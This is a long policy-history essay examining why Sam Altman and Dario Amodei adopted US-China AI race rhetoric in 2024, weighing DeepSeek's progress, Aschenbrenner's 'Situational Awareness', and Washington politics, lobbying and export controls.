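R1 cannot explain why Altman and Amodei took up race rhetoric, because both had done so before its release on 20 January 2025. By then Altman's op-ed was nearly six months old and Amodei's essay three months old. Amodei's *Wall Street Journal* op-ed with Pottinger had also appeared two weeks before R1, although it came after V3. R1 may have helped both men persuade others, as it made Chinese AI front-page news, and a week after its release Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

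Insiders may have seen the trend sooner. DeepSeek published a detailed technical paper with V2 in May 2024, and an expert would have noticed how little computation the company had used. V2 was also so cheap that larger Chinese companies cut their prices within weeks. Altman and Amodei had staff who could read the paper and try the model, so they might well have been worried by July even though the public was not.

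Insiders had some private evidence too. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's models the previous autumn. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a technique known as distillation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) says that Anthropic later documented distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which involved more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company that saw this happening would know better than outsiders how quickly its rivals were learning. But Microsoft's discovery came after Altman's op-ed, and Anthropic's report came much later.

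Inside knowledge could also have been reassuring. Altman wrote the op-ed seven weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview, so he presumably knew that Chinese models were further behind OpenAI's best model than outsiders could see.

Altman's choice of evidence is more telling. He cited Putin's remark and China's 2030 goal, which both dated from 2017 and are odd choices for someone whom Chinese progress in 2024 had just persuaded. He may have left out recent progress because an op-ed for general readers has little room for technical detail, and few of those readers had heard of DeepSeek in July 2024. Still, once DeepSeek was well known, OpenAI was quick to use it as evidence, telling the government in March 2025 that it showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

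In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published nine days after R1 came out, Amodei wrote that V3 was the real innovation and that Anthropic had noticed it a month earlier. He judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older, and called it an expected point on a long curve of falling costs. This suggests that V3 didn't surprise him, and if he had expected something like it all along, Chinese progress in 2024 gave him little reason to change his mind.

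He had changed his mind at some point, however. The Cairo Review quotes his 2017 warning that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By July 2023, he was asking the Senate for export limits. No Chinese model had matched GPT-4 by then, so DeepSeek did not cause the shift in his views.

China's AI progress in 2024 is a poor explanation for the timing of Altman's op-ed and only a slightly better one for Amodei's essay. It may have made both men more confident or more willing to speak. But both could have considered China a serious competitor without it, and neither said at the time that a particular Chinese model had changed his view.

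### How the judgement has held up

Altman wrote in July 2024 that the United States led in AI but could not count on keeping its lead. So far it has stayed ahead. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American ones.

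Estimates for 2026 differ more. After estimating an eight-month lag for DeepSeek's V4, CAISI found a shorter one for GLM-5.2, which Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's overall ability level with that of an OpenAI model from six months earlier. On cybersecurity tasks, it matched an Anthropic model only four months older. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That is a rough guide to China's position, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

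Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is the most serious challenge to the view that China remains well behind. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley and Washington because it might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reported that Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, ranked K3 above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and behind only the two companies' newest models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months.

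British and American government testers were less impressed. Their joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found K3 significantly below the latest frontier models at cybersecurity tasks. The study was preliminary and covered only one field, so it doesn't refute Fedasiuk. But DeepSeek's V4 showed the same pattern, looking nearly level in some comparisons and well behind in the government's own tests.

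Altman and Amodei were therefore right to think that Chinese companies could stay close behind. They had less reason to fear that China was about to take the lead, and two years later it still hadn't. A lag of several months may also be harder to change than either man's argument assumed. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI knowledge spreads through published papers, distillation and researchers who change employers. Rivals can also learn from a success whose method stays secret. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, but its release showed that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek had R1 ready four months later. On this account, American companies that speed up will also speed up their Chinese competitors.

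A six-month lead is little more than a commercial advantage if AI improves steadily, but it could be decisive if AI starts to improve itself as fast as Amodei thinks it may. His fear came mainly from this forecast, and much less from anything Chinese companies did in 2024, so he could sincerely find the same measurements much more frightening than his critics did.

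## How much did Aschenbrenner's essay and calls for a national AGI project matter?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published a book-length essay arguing that AI would soon start to improve itself. It came out seven weeks before Altman's op-ed, so it might have prompted the change in the leaders' language if Chinese models did not.

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany and graduated from Columbia University at 19. He then worked for a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until FTX collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a planning document with three outside researchers for comment, and that the real reason was a memo in which he called OpenAI's protection against foreign theft "egregiously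 insufficient" (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*). OpenAI denies that his security warnings led to his dismissal.

### The argument of "Situational Awareness"

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) began by extrapolating from the progress between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. He likened them to a preschooler and a smart high-school student, and thought another jump of that size was likely by 2027. The computing power used to train the largest models was roughly tripling each year, and he estimated that better algorithms were also making that computing power about three times as effective each year. Together these trends would make training about ten times as effective each year, or 10,000 times over four years.

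He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing the limits that kept models from using the abilities they had. He told Patel that GPT-4 could think about a problem for the equivalent of about three minutes, and that a model able to think for months would be far more useful. Three months later OpenAI released o1-preview, a first step toward models that think for longer.

Aschenbrenner next argued that once AI could do the work of an AI researcher, a company could run hundreds of millions of copies, which might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. A lead of a few months could then be decisive.

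Aschenbrenner argued that American companies might lose their lead before then because they guarded their work so badly. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that they treated security as an afterthought and were practically handing the secrets of AGI to the Chinese government. A spy could steal a finished model or just the methods for building one, which he thought someone could explain in an hour-long phone call.

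*The Free World Must Prevail* is the chapter of Aschenbrenner's essay closest to race rhetoric. It uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. An American-led coalition, with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He thought China could compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing the algorithms.

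Aschenbrenner gave evidence of what China could do, but almost none that it was trying to build AGI. He rated Chinese models as at best equal to those of second-tier American companies, and wrote about what would follow "if and when" the Communist Party recognised AGI's importance. He expected AI's growing abilities and revenues to prompt that recognition, and wanted the United States to plan for a full Chinese effort. His essay could therefore give company leaders a reason to fear a future Chinese programme.

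Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a long lead partly for safety. With a two-year lead, it could delay for, say, six months while researchers checked that they could control their systems, but with only two months it would probably rush. He dismissed a safety treaty as fanciful, because a country that cheated might pull decisively ahead within months. Once the United States was clearly winning, he thought it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on China's AI.

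In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He suggested that the companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and did not necessarily expect nationalisation. He thought that no company alone could withstand a determined Chinese spying campaign, and that no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon. He described this mainly as a prediction, but also called the project "the only sane" option.

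### Doubts about the forecast and its author

In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) questioned the forecast of AGI by 2027, arguing that language models could not reason and invented facts, and that developers might run out of good training data. GPT-4 got fewer than 10% of multiplication-style problems right once the numbers reached five digits, and the best model scored 43% on a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84%. Surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would automate work like AI research by 2060.

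Most of these technical objections have not held up. OpenAI released o1-preview six weeks after the article appeared, and later reasoning models did much of what Kannegieter had thought would need new methods. Kannegieter also worried that leaders who expected an existential contest to end within three years could justify almost anything, as Americans had justified the Vietnam War and coups in Latin America. That danger remains even if the forecast is right. But fast progress weakens Kannegieter's hope for an extra decade to solve safety problems and build trust between countries, though it doesn't support Aschenbrenner's expectations about China.

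Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. When he published the essay, he was launching an investment fund, Situational Awareness LP, backed by Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By October 2025, according to Goldman, the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, and it had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. It bet on chipmakers, infrastructure builders and power suppliers, the kinds of companies that would receive much of the money he expected Congress to spend.

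Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who once shared a home with Aschenbrenner, defends Aschenbrenner's fund as a way to gain a credible voice in finance by backing his own forecast. A spokesperson for the fund said Aschenbrenner had put almost all of his wealth into it. That is good evidence that he believes spending on AI will keep rising, but much weaker evidence that he believes democracies must win, because the fund could profit from an AI boom whoever was ahead.

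### From San Francisco to Washington

Goldman reports that technology founders, investors and national-security officials passed the essay around, and Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab invited Aschenbrenner to discuss it with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson on 30 September 2024. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, told Goldman he thought some general would read it and decide it required action.

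It is harder to tell what these readers did as a result. In July 2024, six weeks after the essay came out, The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* reported on a plan for a series of projects to develop military technology. The timing is consistent with the essay having had an influence, but the shared comparison to the Manhattan Project is weak evidence of it. Americans often invoke the Manhattan Project when they want the government to do something big, and Altman had reportedly used the phrase about AI in 2015.

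The draft order also differed from Aschenbrenner's proposal on government control. It would have started an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and the Post expected the approach to favour Silicon Valley's companies and investors. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to vet AGI researchers, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave. Whoever drafted the order could have taken the wartime comparison from his essay and ignored nearly everything he said about control.

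The closest official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November, made 32 recommendations, the first of which was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which would oblige manufacturers to fill those orders ahead of others.

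The recommendation does not mention Aschenbrenner. The commissioners had time to absorb his ideas, because the report was current to 11 October, four months after his essay was published. But they gave so little reasoning about AGI that there is hardly anything to compare with his.

They gave no evidence of a Chinese AGI programme alongside the recommendation either. Their chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that China was having "mixed success". It described Chinese work on AI for economic growth and for military uses such as unmanned vehicles. It also mentioned many government-led and "ostensibly private" efforts to develop advanced models. These could include attempts at AGI, but they do not amount to a national programme to build it.

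The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the whole 793-page report for something stronger. He wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that it mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commissioners had received classified briefings and may have known more than they could publish, but in that case they could at least have told Congress that secret evidence existed.

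Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four and the Americans had dozens, but the warning still helped justify a large military build-up.

Some of Aschenbrenner's former associates fear that he is helping to cause a race in the same way. A former strategist in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI safety, told Goldman that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". In his essay, Aschenbrenner partly answers this concern by predicting that China would notice AGI whatever Americans said. He may be right, but noticing AGI is different from hearing an official American body propose a wartime programme to get it first. He also wrote that both sides would be strongly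 tempted to attack each other's data centres before either pulled ahead. If so, announcing such a programme could be dangerous even if China was going to compete anyway.

The idea still had supporters in 2025. Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners about it in February. That spring, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a project might work, cited Aschenbrenner's essay, Ivanka Trump's post about it and the Commission's report. In July the energy secretary, Chris Wright, joined the calls for a second Manhattan Project, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*.

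The government adopted the Manhattan Project comparison in November 2025, when the White House described Trump's new Genesis Mission as comparable in urgency and ambition (Hendrix, 2025). But the mission's purpose was to turn government data into scientific discoveries, with the Department of Energy and its laboratories working alongside companies and universities (Beaumont, 2025). This was a much more limited project than merging the leading AI companies to build superintelligence.

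### Did the essay change what Altman and Amodei said?

Neither Altman nor Amodei is known to have credited the essay with changing his mind, so any case for its influence has to rest on personal connections, timing and similar ideas.

Both men could have heard the argument before June 2024. A former OpenAI employee told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had previewed some of the essay's themes in a company-wide talk, and he had also taken his security concerns to the board. In the essay's acknowledgements, he thanks Avital Balwit, now Amodei's chief of staff, for "formative discussions". Balwit had worked with him at the FTX charity, and by October 2025 they were engaged.

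The essay's publication date is therefore a less reliable test of its influence than it seems. Altman called for a US-led coalition four weeks before the essay came out, but possibly after Aschenbrenner's talk. Aschenbrenner may instead have got the ideas from the companies, since he thanked people who had influenced him.

There is good evidence that many of the essay's ideas were already circulating in Silicon Valley. Aschenbrenner said he had drawn on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the result a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. An expert on AI governance told Goldman that he had taken what was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. If so, the essay would resemble the leaders' later statements even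 if they had not read it. It probably had more effect on officials and investors, who had not been hearing these ideas at work for years.

Like the essay, Altman's op-ed asked for better security, more power plants and a democratic coalition, but Altman had raised all of these subjects at Brookings in May. He also disagreed with Aschenbrenner about where to build data centres. Aschenbrenner wanted the largest ones in the United States and warned against putting them in "dictatorships that offer easy money", while Altman wanted clear rules for building them abroad. Altman left out automated AI research, which was Aschenbrenner's main reason for thinking a few months could decide everything.

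Amodei's October essay is closer to Aschenbrenner's. Both men wanted democracies to take the lead and then offer other countries a share of the benefits, and both cited Atoms for Peace as a model. Amodei later gave the example of spending six months of a two-year lead on safety, the same figures Aschenbrenner had used.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner also differed in important ways. Amodei relied heavily on chip controls, whereas Aschenbrenner thought China could probably make good enough chips and that electricity would be the tighter limit. Amodei's coalition would promote democracy, while Aschenbrenner was prepared to promise China that nobody would interfere in its affairs. Amodei also named the forthcoming RAND paper as a source for his entente strategy, and he had asked the Senate for export limits more than ten months before Aschenbrenner published. The two men were clearly part of the same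 debate, but that doesn't show that Amodei got his position from the essay.

### The part the leaders left out

Aschenbrenner's proposal for a government AGI project is the best test of his influence, because it was the least familiar of his main ideas. He wrote that he had often raised it with friends in San Francisco over the previous year, and that most were surprised but tended to agree after thinking about it. In 2024, Altman and Amodei wanted the government's help against China, but neither called for a government project or asked the government to take over their companies.

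This needs explaining, because a national project follows fairly naturally from beliefs the company leaders shared with Aschenbrenner. If the first country to build powerful AI may be able to dominate the rest, it is hard to see why a private citizen should control that AI. Aschenbrenner asked his readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He thought the head of a company with superintelligence might even be able to overthrow the American government.

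Self-interest is one likely reason for their silence. In a merger, the leaders would have lost control of their companies, and their investors would have had to wait for profits, which Aschenbrenner expected to come after the military emergency. Altman had been more open to a public project in May 2023, when he suggested a joint one under the major governments. By July 2024 OpenAI was far more valuable, and he had more to lose from government control.

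A leader could also have opposed the project for good reasons. Aschenbrenner himself wasn't confident that the government would run it competently, and he expected officials to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". The project would give enormous power to whoever was president, which Aschenbrenner accepted "regardless of the Administration". To China, it would also look more like a weapons programme than commercial research does. Amodei's doubts in 2024 about how much AI would speed up its own development would also have made wartime command of research seem less necessary to him.

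Still, Altman and Amodei seem to have shared the parts of Aschenbrenner's argument that were already common in their companies, but not to have endorsed the part that would have ended those companies' independence. They had less to fear from the Commission's version of a Manhattan Project, because it would have offered AI companies long contracts and priority supplies without requiring them to merge.

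## What did Washington want to hear in 2024?

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or see it banned in the United States. The House had passed a standalone version in March by 352 votes to 65. The journalist David Remnick said on WNYC Studios' *How a Tech Executive Lobbied Lawmakers for the TikTok Ban* that the ban was one of very few subjects with bipartisan support in Washington. Congress had passed hardly any other technology laws in decades, so company leaders who wanted help from both parties could easily see that arguments about the threat from China worked.

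### A consensus older than ChatGPT

The first Trump administration began this turn against China. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the administration's 2017 National Security Strategy was the first to treat China's economic rise as an immediate military threat, and Congress later barred federal agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Joe Biden went further, partly because rivalry with China helped him justify expensive industrial policy. In August 2022 he signed the bipartisan CHIPS and Science Act, which put $52 billion into American chip manufacturing and research. The AI companies therefore had a recent example of rivalry with China helping an industry win public money.

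A month later, Biden's national security adviser set a more ambitious goal for export controls. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, but Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The Commerce Department announced the new controls three weeks later.

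CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes three layers of controls, which cut China off from the best AI chips, the software and machines it would need to make its own, and the parts it would need to build those machines. Officials spent the next two years closing gaps. The 2022 rules depended partly on how quickly a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay under that limit. In October 2023 officials replaced the limit with tests of a chip's computing power, both in total and relative to its size. In December 2024 they extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), both parties in Congress welcomed the controls, and Republicans wanted more.

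In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. At its first hearing, the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, called the committee's work bipartisan. In April about ten members went to California. They planned to meet leaders of Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft, according to Axios' *Lawmakers to meet with Iger, Cook, other execs about China* (2023). The Hoover Institution, which hosted them for a day and a half, listed Microsoft's Brad Smith among its speakers. The members also met AI executives, according to Grimes's *Select Committee on CCP Chairman Gallagher Discusses Recent California Trip* (2023). The committee's Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher, said afterwards, "we want American companies on Team America".

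### How senators talked about AI

Six weeks after that trip, Altman appeared at the first of six hearings on AI oversight held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Rachel Leach studied all six, about 15 hours of testimony, in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. She found three ideas that industry witnesses often raised and senators often accepted: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building technology that served the country's values and interests. She calls the third idea "AI nationalism".

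By April 2024, speakers in the Senate were using China to support quite different conclusions about AI. At Altman's hearing in May 2023, Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, said China was insisting that its AI reinforce the Communist Party's core values. He wanted to promote AI that "strengthens open markets, open societies, and democracy". Altman drew a similar contrast in his op-ed fourteen months later. In September 2023 William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to balance national security and the risk of abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". In April 2024 Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects faked videos, warned them not to copy China's state-driven approach to regulation.

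Leach argues that industry witnesses introduced the national framing and senators then took it up. Her quotations don't establish that order, because Coons spoke four months before Dally. Altman also mentioned democratic values and American leadership at the May hearing, so he and Coons may both have been repeating ideas already common in Washington. Leach doesn't count how often each theme came up, so her study can't show whether AI nationalism grew between 2023 and 2024. It does show that Altman had heard a senator contrast democratic and Chinese AI more than a year before he published his own version.

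### Why China became the safer argument

Altman spent much of 2023 calling for an international authority, which is odd if Washington was already so receptive. One explanation is that officials then wanted to hear about safety too. In July 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to promise safety tests. In September the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, invited Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg to a closed meeting about regulating AI. In October Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their test results to the government. A leader adapting to Washington in 2023 would have talked about danger and oversight, as Altman did, although nobody there needed him to propose an international inspectorate.

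That argument had become less useful by the summer of 2024. In May, Schumer and three other senators, two of them Republicans, published a roadmap for AI policy. Its most concrete recommendation was that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and development, a figure they took from Eric Schmidt's commission. The roadmap left most of the work on regulation to Senate committees and did not propose the licensing agency that Altman had requested a year earlier.

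In July the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" AI order and instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The passage on AI did not mention China, which the platform treated mainly as a trade problem. But it made Biden's approach to safety a partisan matter. Companies could talk about staying ahead of China without much risk of annoying either party's candidate, whereas asking for more safety rules now risked annoying Trump.

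Officials had been hawkish for years, but in 2024 the main alternative argument lost much of its Republican support. If Washington politics explains the timing, this shift is probably the reason. That is an inference, since neither Altman nor Amodei is on record as saying he changed his emphasis because of it.

Calling for cooperation with China carried political risk. According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, four senior Republicans wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in August 2023 after reports that she was considering a working group with the Chinese government. The Biden administration still went ahead with the Geneva talks in May 2024. Altman's July proposal for a US-led coalition that would still talk to Beijing was therefore very close to the administration's position.

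### The Hill and Valley Forum

Some investors had been bringing venture capitalists and lawmakers together since 2022, when Jacob Helberg, a former Google policy adviser, held a dinner in Washington for about 100 of them. The dinners became the Hill and Valley Forum. The investor Peter Thiel spoke at one in March 2023, the day before TikTok's chief executive testified to Congress. Bloomberg's *China Hawks Dine on Seared Branzino And Lament Threat to US* (2023) reported that some members of the group had a financial interest in TikTok's competitors and in AI start-ups.

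The New York Times (2024) reported that by March 2024, Silicon Valley's leaders were using the tension with China to lobby for their interests in AI. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, told the newspaper that it had become more critical to "treat China as an adversary" and that he was worried about Western values competing with Chinese ones.

The forum held its first public event on 1 May, a week after Biden signed the TikTok law. The speakers included Schumer, his fellow Democrat Cory Booker and the Republican John Thune. One subject was America's readiness for an "AI Pearl Harbor". Researchers from Anthropic and Scale AI were also on the programme to assess the global balance of power in AI, according to The Washington Times (2024). Anthropic was therefore part of this conversation five months before Amodei published his essay.

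Helberg and his associates were drafting an executive order for a possible Trump presidency that would undo Biden's AI rules and steer the government towards AI grants and contracts, according to *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*, a Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald. A video message from Donald Trump closed the forum. Newcomer, a publication about start-ups and venture capital, doubted that the event was really bipartisan and reported that hardly anyone on stage mentioned Trump's opposition to the TikTok bill. The organisers seem to have understood that concern about China could bring Democratic senators to the same event as people preparing for Trump's return.

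Altman officiated at Helberg's wedding, so Altman probably knew how well the argument was working in Congress. But their friendship is poor evidence of where Altman got his opinions.

### The dates side by side

Company leaders' statements are in bold.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 September 2022 | Sullivan calls for the largest possible lead in advanced chips |
| 7 October 2022 | The Commerce Department announces the chip controls |
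| January 2023 | The House creates its select committee on the Chinese Communist Party |
| **May and June 2023** | **Altman proposes an international authority and appeals for cooperation in Beijing** |
| **25 July 2023** | **Amodei asks senators for export limits** |
| 24 April 2024 | Biden signs the TikTok law |
| 1 May 2024 | The Hill and Valley Forum holds its first public event |
| **7 May 2024** | **Altman calls for a US-led coalition at Brookings** |
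| 15 May 2024 | Four senators publish the AI roadmap |
| July 2024 | Republicans adopt their platform |
| **25 July 2024** | **Altman publishes his op-ed** |
| **October 2024** | **Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*** |
| 24 October 2024 | Biden issues the National Security Memorandum on AI |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the election |
| **6 January 2025** | **Amodei and Pottinger publish their op-ed** |

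Altman's op-ed and Amodei's essay appeared before Trump won the election, but the prospect of his victory could have influenced both.

Official and corporate language had become similar. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". It told officials to speed up permits for data centres and power plants, treat foreign spying on AI developers as an intelligence priority, and make it easier for skilled foreigners to get visas. Altman had asked for faster permits in July, along with better protection against theft. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) named China and said that "our lead is not guaranteed", much as Altman had.

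But Altman can't have inspired the memorandum, because Biden had ordered it in October 2023. The order gave officials 270 days to send him a draft, so it was due on 26 July 2024, the day after Altman's op-ed. The timing may be a coincidence, or Altman may have been trying to influence a document he knew was coming. Sullivan said he had met the heads of AI companies over the previous four years, so each side had plenty of time to pick up the other's vocabulary.

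The memorandum also kept the safety agenda. It assigned the government's AI Safety Institute to test new models with companies' consent, and Sullivan argued that trustworthy AI would let the country move faster. Biden's officials were therefore not asking company leaders to choose between safety and beating China, so pressure from the administration doesn't explain why Altman gave safety much less attention in the op-ed than he had in 2023.

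### How the companies adapted

OpenAI and Anthropic had very little presence in Washington at the start of 2023. OpenAI hired its first in-house lobbyist that year and had three lobbyists in all. According to *AI Lobby Expands*, it added more in 2024, including the former Republican senator Norm Coleman, and its global affairs department had grown to 35 people and was on track to reach 50 by the end of the year. OpenAI later put Chris Lehane, who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House, in charge of that department. Anthropic increased its outside lobbyists from three to five and hired one in-house.

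Lobbying spending grew too. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from federal disclosures, and those for the technology industry come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025).

| | 2023 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | 577% |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | 157% |
| Technology industry | $68 million | $85.6 million | 26% |

Anthropic has since become the bigger lobbying spender of the two. It spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, and export controls were among the main subjects it lobbied on, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

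These figures show that the companies were paying more attention to Washington just as their leaders took up race rhetoric, but not what the lobbyists said. Young companies that grow quickly usually hire lobbyists, and these two had regulation to worry about regardless of their views on China. OpenAI also still supported a Senate bill to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. But people like Coleman and Lehane know what persuades politicians, so a company that employed them would probably start to sound more like its audience.

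Altman's requests in July suited either party. Democrats had already backed public spending on chip factories, and Republicans liked faster permits. The day after the election, he congratulated Trump on social media and wrote that the United States had to keep its lead in developing AI "with democratic values". He could have written much the same to Harris if she had won. A week later OpenAI presented a plan for American AI infrastructure, which called for an alliance of countries to compete with China.

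### Who persuaded whom?

Judging by the dates, the companies seem to have followed the government. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that he had seen competition with China as a defining feature of geopolitics "from the beginning". He had a policy on advanced chips before ChatGPT existed and almost two years before Altman's op-ed.

The Cairo Review traces part of that policy's origin to people who worried about dangerous AI and saw control of computing power as a way to limit it. Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, co-wrote an influential 2018 report on the misuse of AI that made computing power an important part of its analysis. This early work was about misuse by anyone, but the Cairo Review says that the focus narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022, and that CSET was an early promoter of the idea that chips could be used to slow China's progress.

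Several officials who worked on the controls had links to CSET, including Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both advised Biden's White House on technology, and Jason Matheny. CSET's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and concerned with catastrophic risks. Transformer reports that the foundation also funded RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, so the publication had little reason to exaggerate the foundation's influence.

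Chhabra told ChinaTalk in *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the development of language models had been "a big focus" in 2022. But he said the reason for the controls that people could most easily understand was that China could use the chips to model nuclear explosions or design weapons. He admitted that such work needed too few chips for the controls to affect it much. So some officials already had something like AGI in mind but explained the policy with a more familiar threat, adapting their argument to Washington before Altman and Amodei did.

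Chhabra's account calls for some caution because he gave it three years later, as Anthropic's head of national security policy, and the company benefits if people believe that the controls were always about frontier AI. Alan Estevez, who ran the export control agency at the time, gives a more conventional reason in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, which is that AI would drive future military operations. The two accounts can both be true, since officials can support the same policy for different reasons.

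Washington would probably have restricted Chinese technology without any of these advisers, since Trump had acted against Huawei and ZTE before most of them took office. They more plausibly influenced which technologies it targeted. Officials worried only about telephone networks or missiles would have had less reason to restrict the chips that train language models, when few people outside the field had used such a model. The hawkish mood came from politicians, but people close to AI companies and AI risk research helped direct it towards frontier AI. Amodei later recommended chip controls to Washington, an idea that had come partly from his own circle.

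That makes it harder to dismiss him as someone who told officials what they wanted to hear. People around him had held similar views before those views were popular. This defence is weaker for Altman, because his most prominent public proposals in 2023 were about international oversight.

### What the audience does not explain

The idea that company leaders were saying what Washington wanted to hear explains well why they used similar language in 2024, and fairly well why they started using it then. It explains their policy requests much less well. Both parties supported tighter chip controls that year, so a leader who only wanted to please them would have asked for tighter controls. Amodei did, but Altman, Brad Smith and Nvidia did not.

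Officials' opinions affected what companies were willing to say about chips. According to Phenomenal World, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested letting China have leading American AI hardware. That summer Jensen Huang persuaded Trump to allow sales of one Nvidia chip to China, and by September other executives were talking about the opportunity to spread American technology around the world. This suggests some companies had wanted more exports all along and waited until it was safe to say so.

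Washington had no settled view on open-weight models in 2024. On 30 July, a week after Zuckerberg's letter, the Commerce Department advised the government to monitor them but not restrict them yet. Zuckerberg and his critics could therefore both cite China in arguing over whether Meta should publish its models, without contradicting official opinion.

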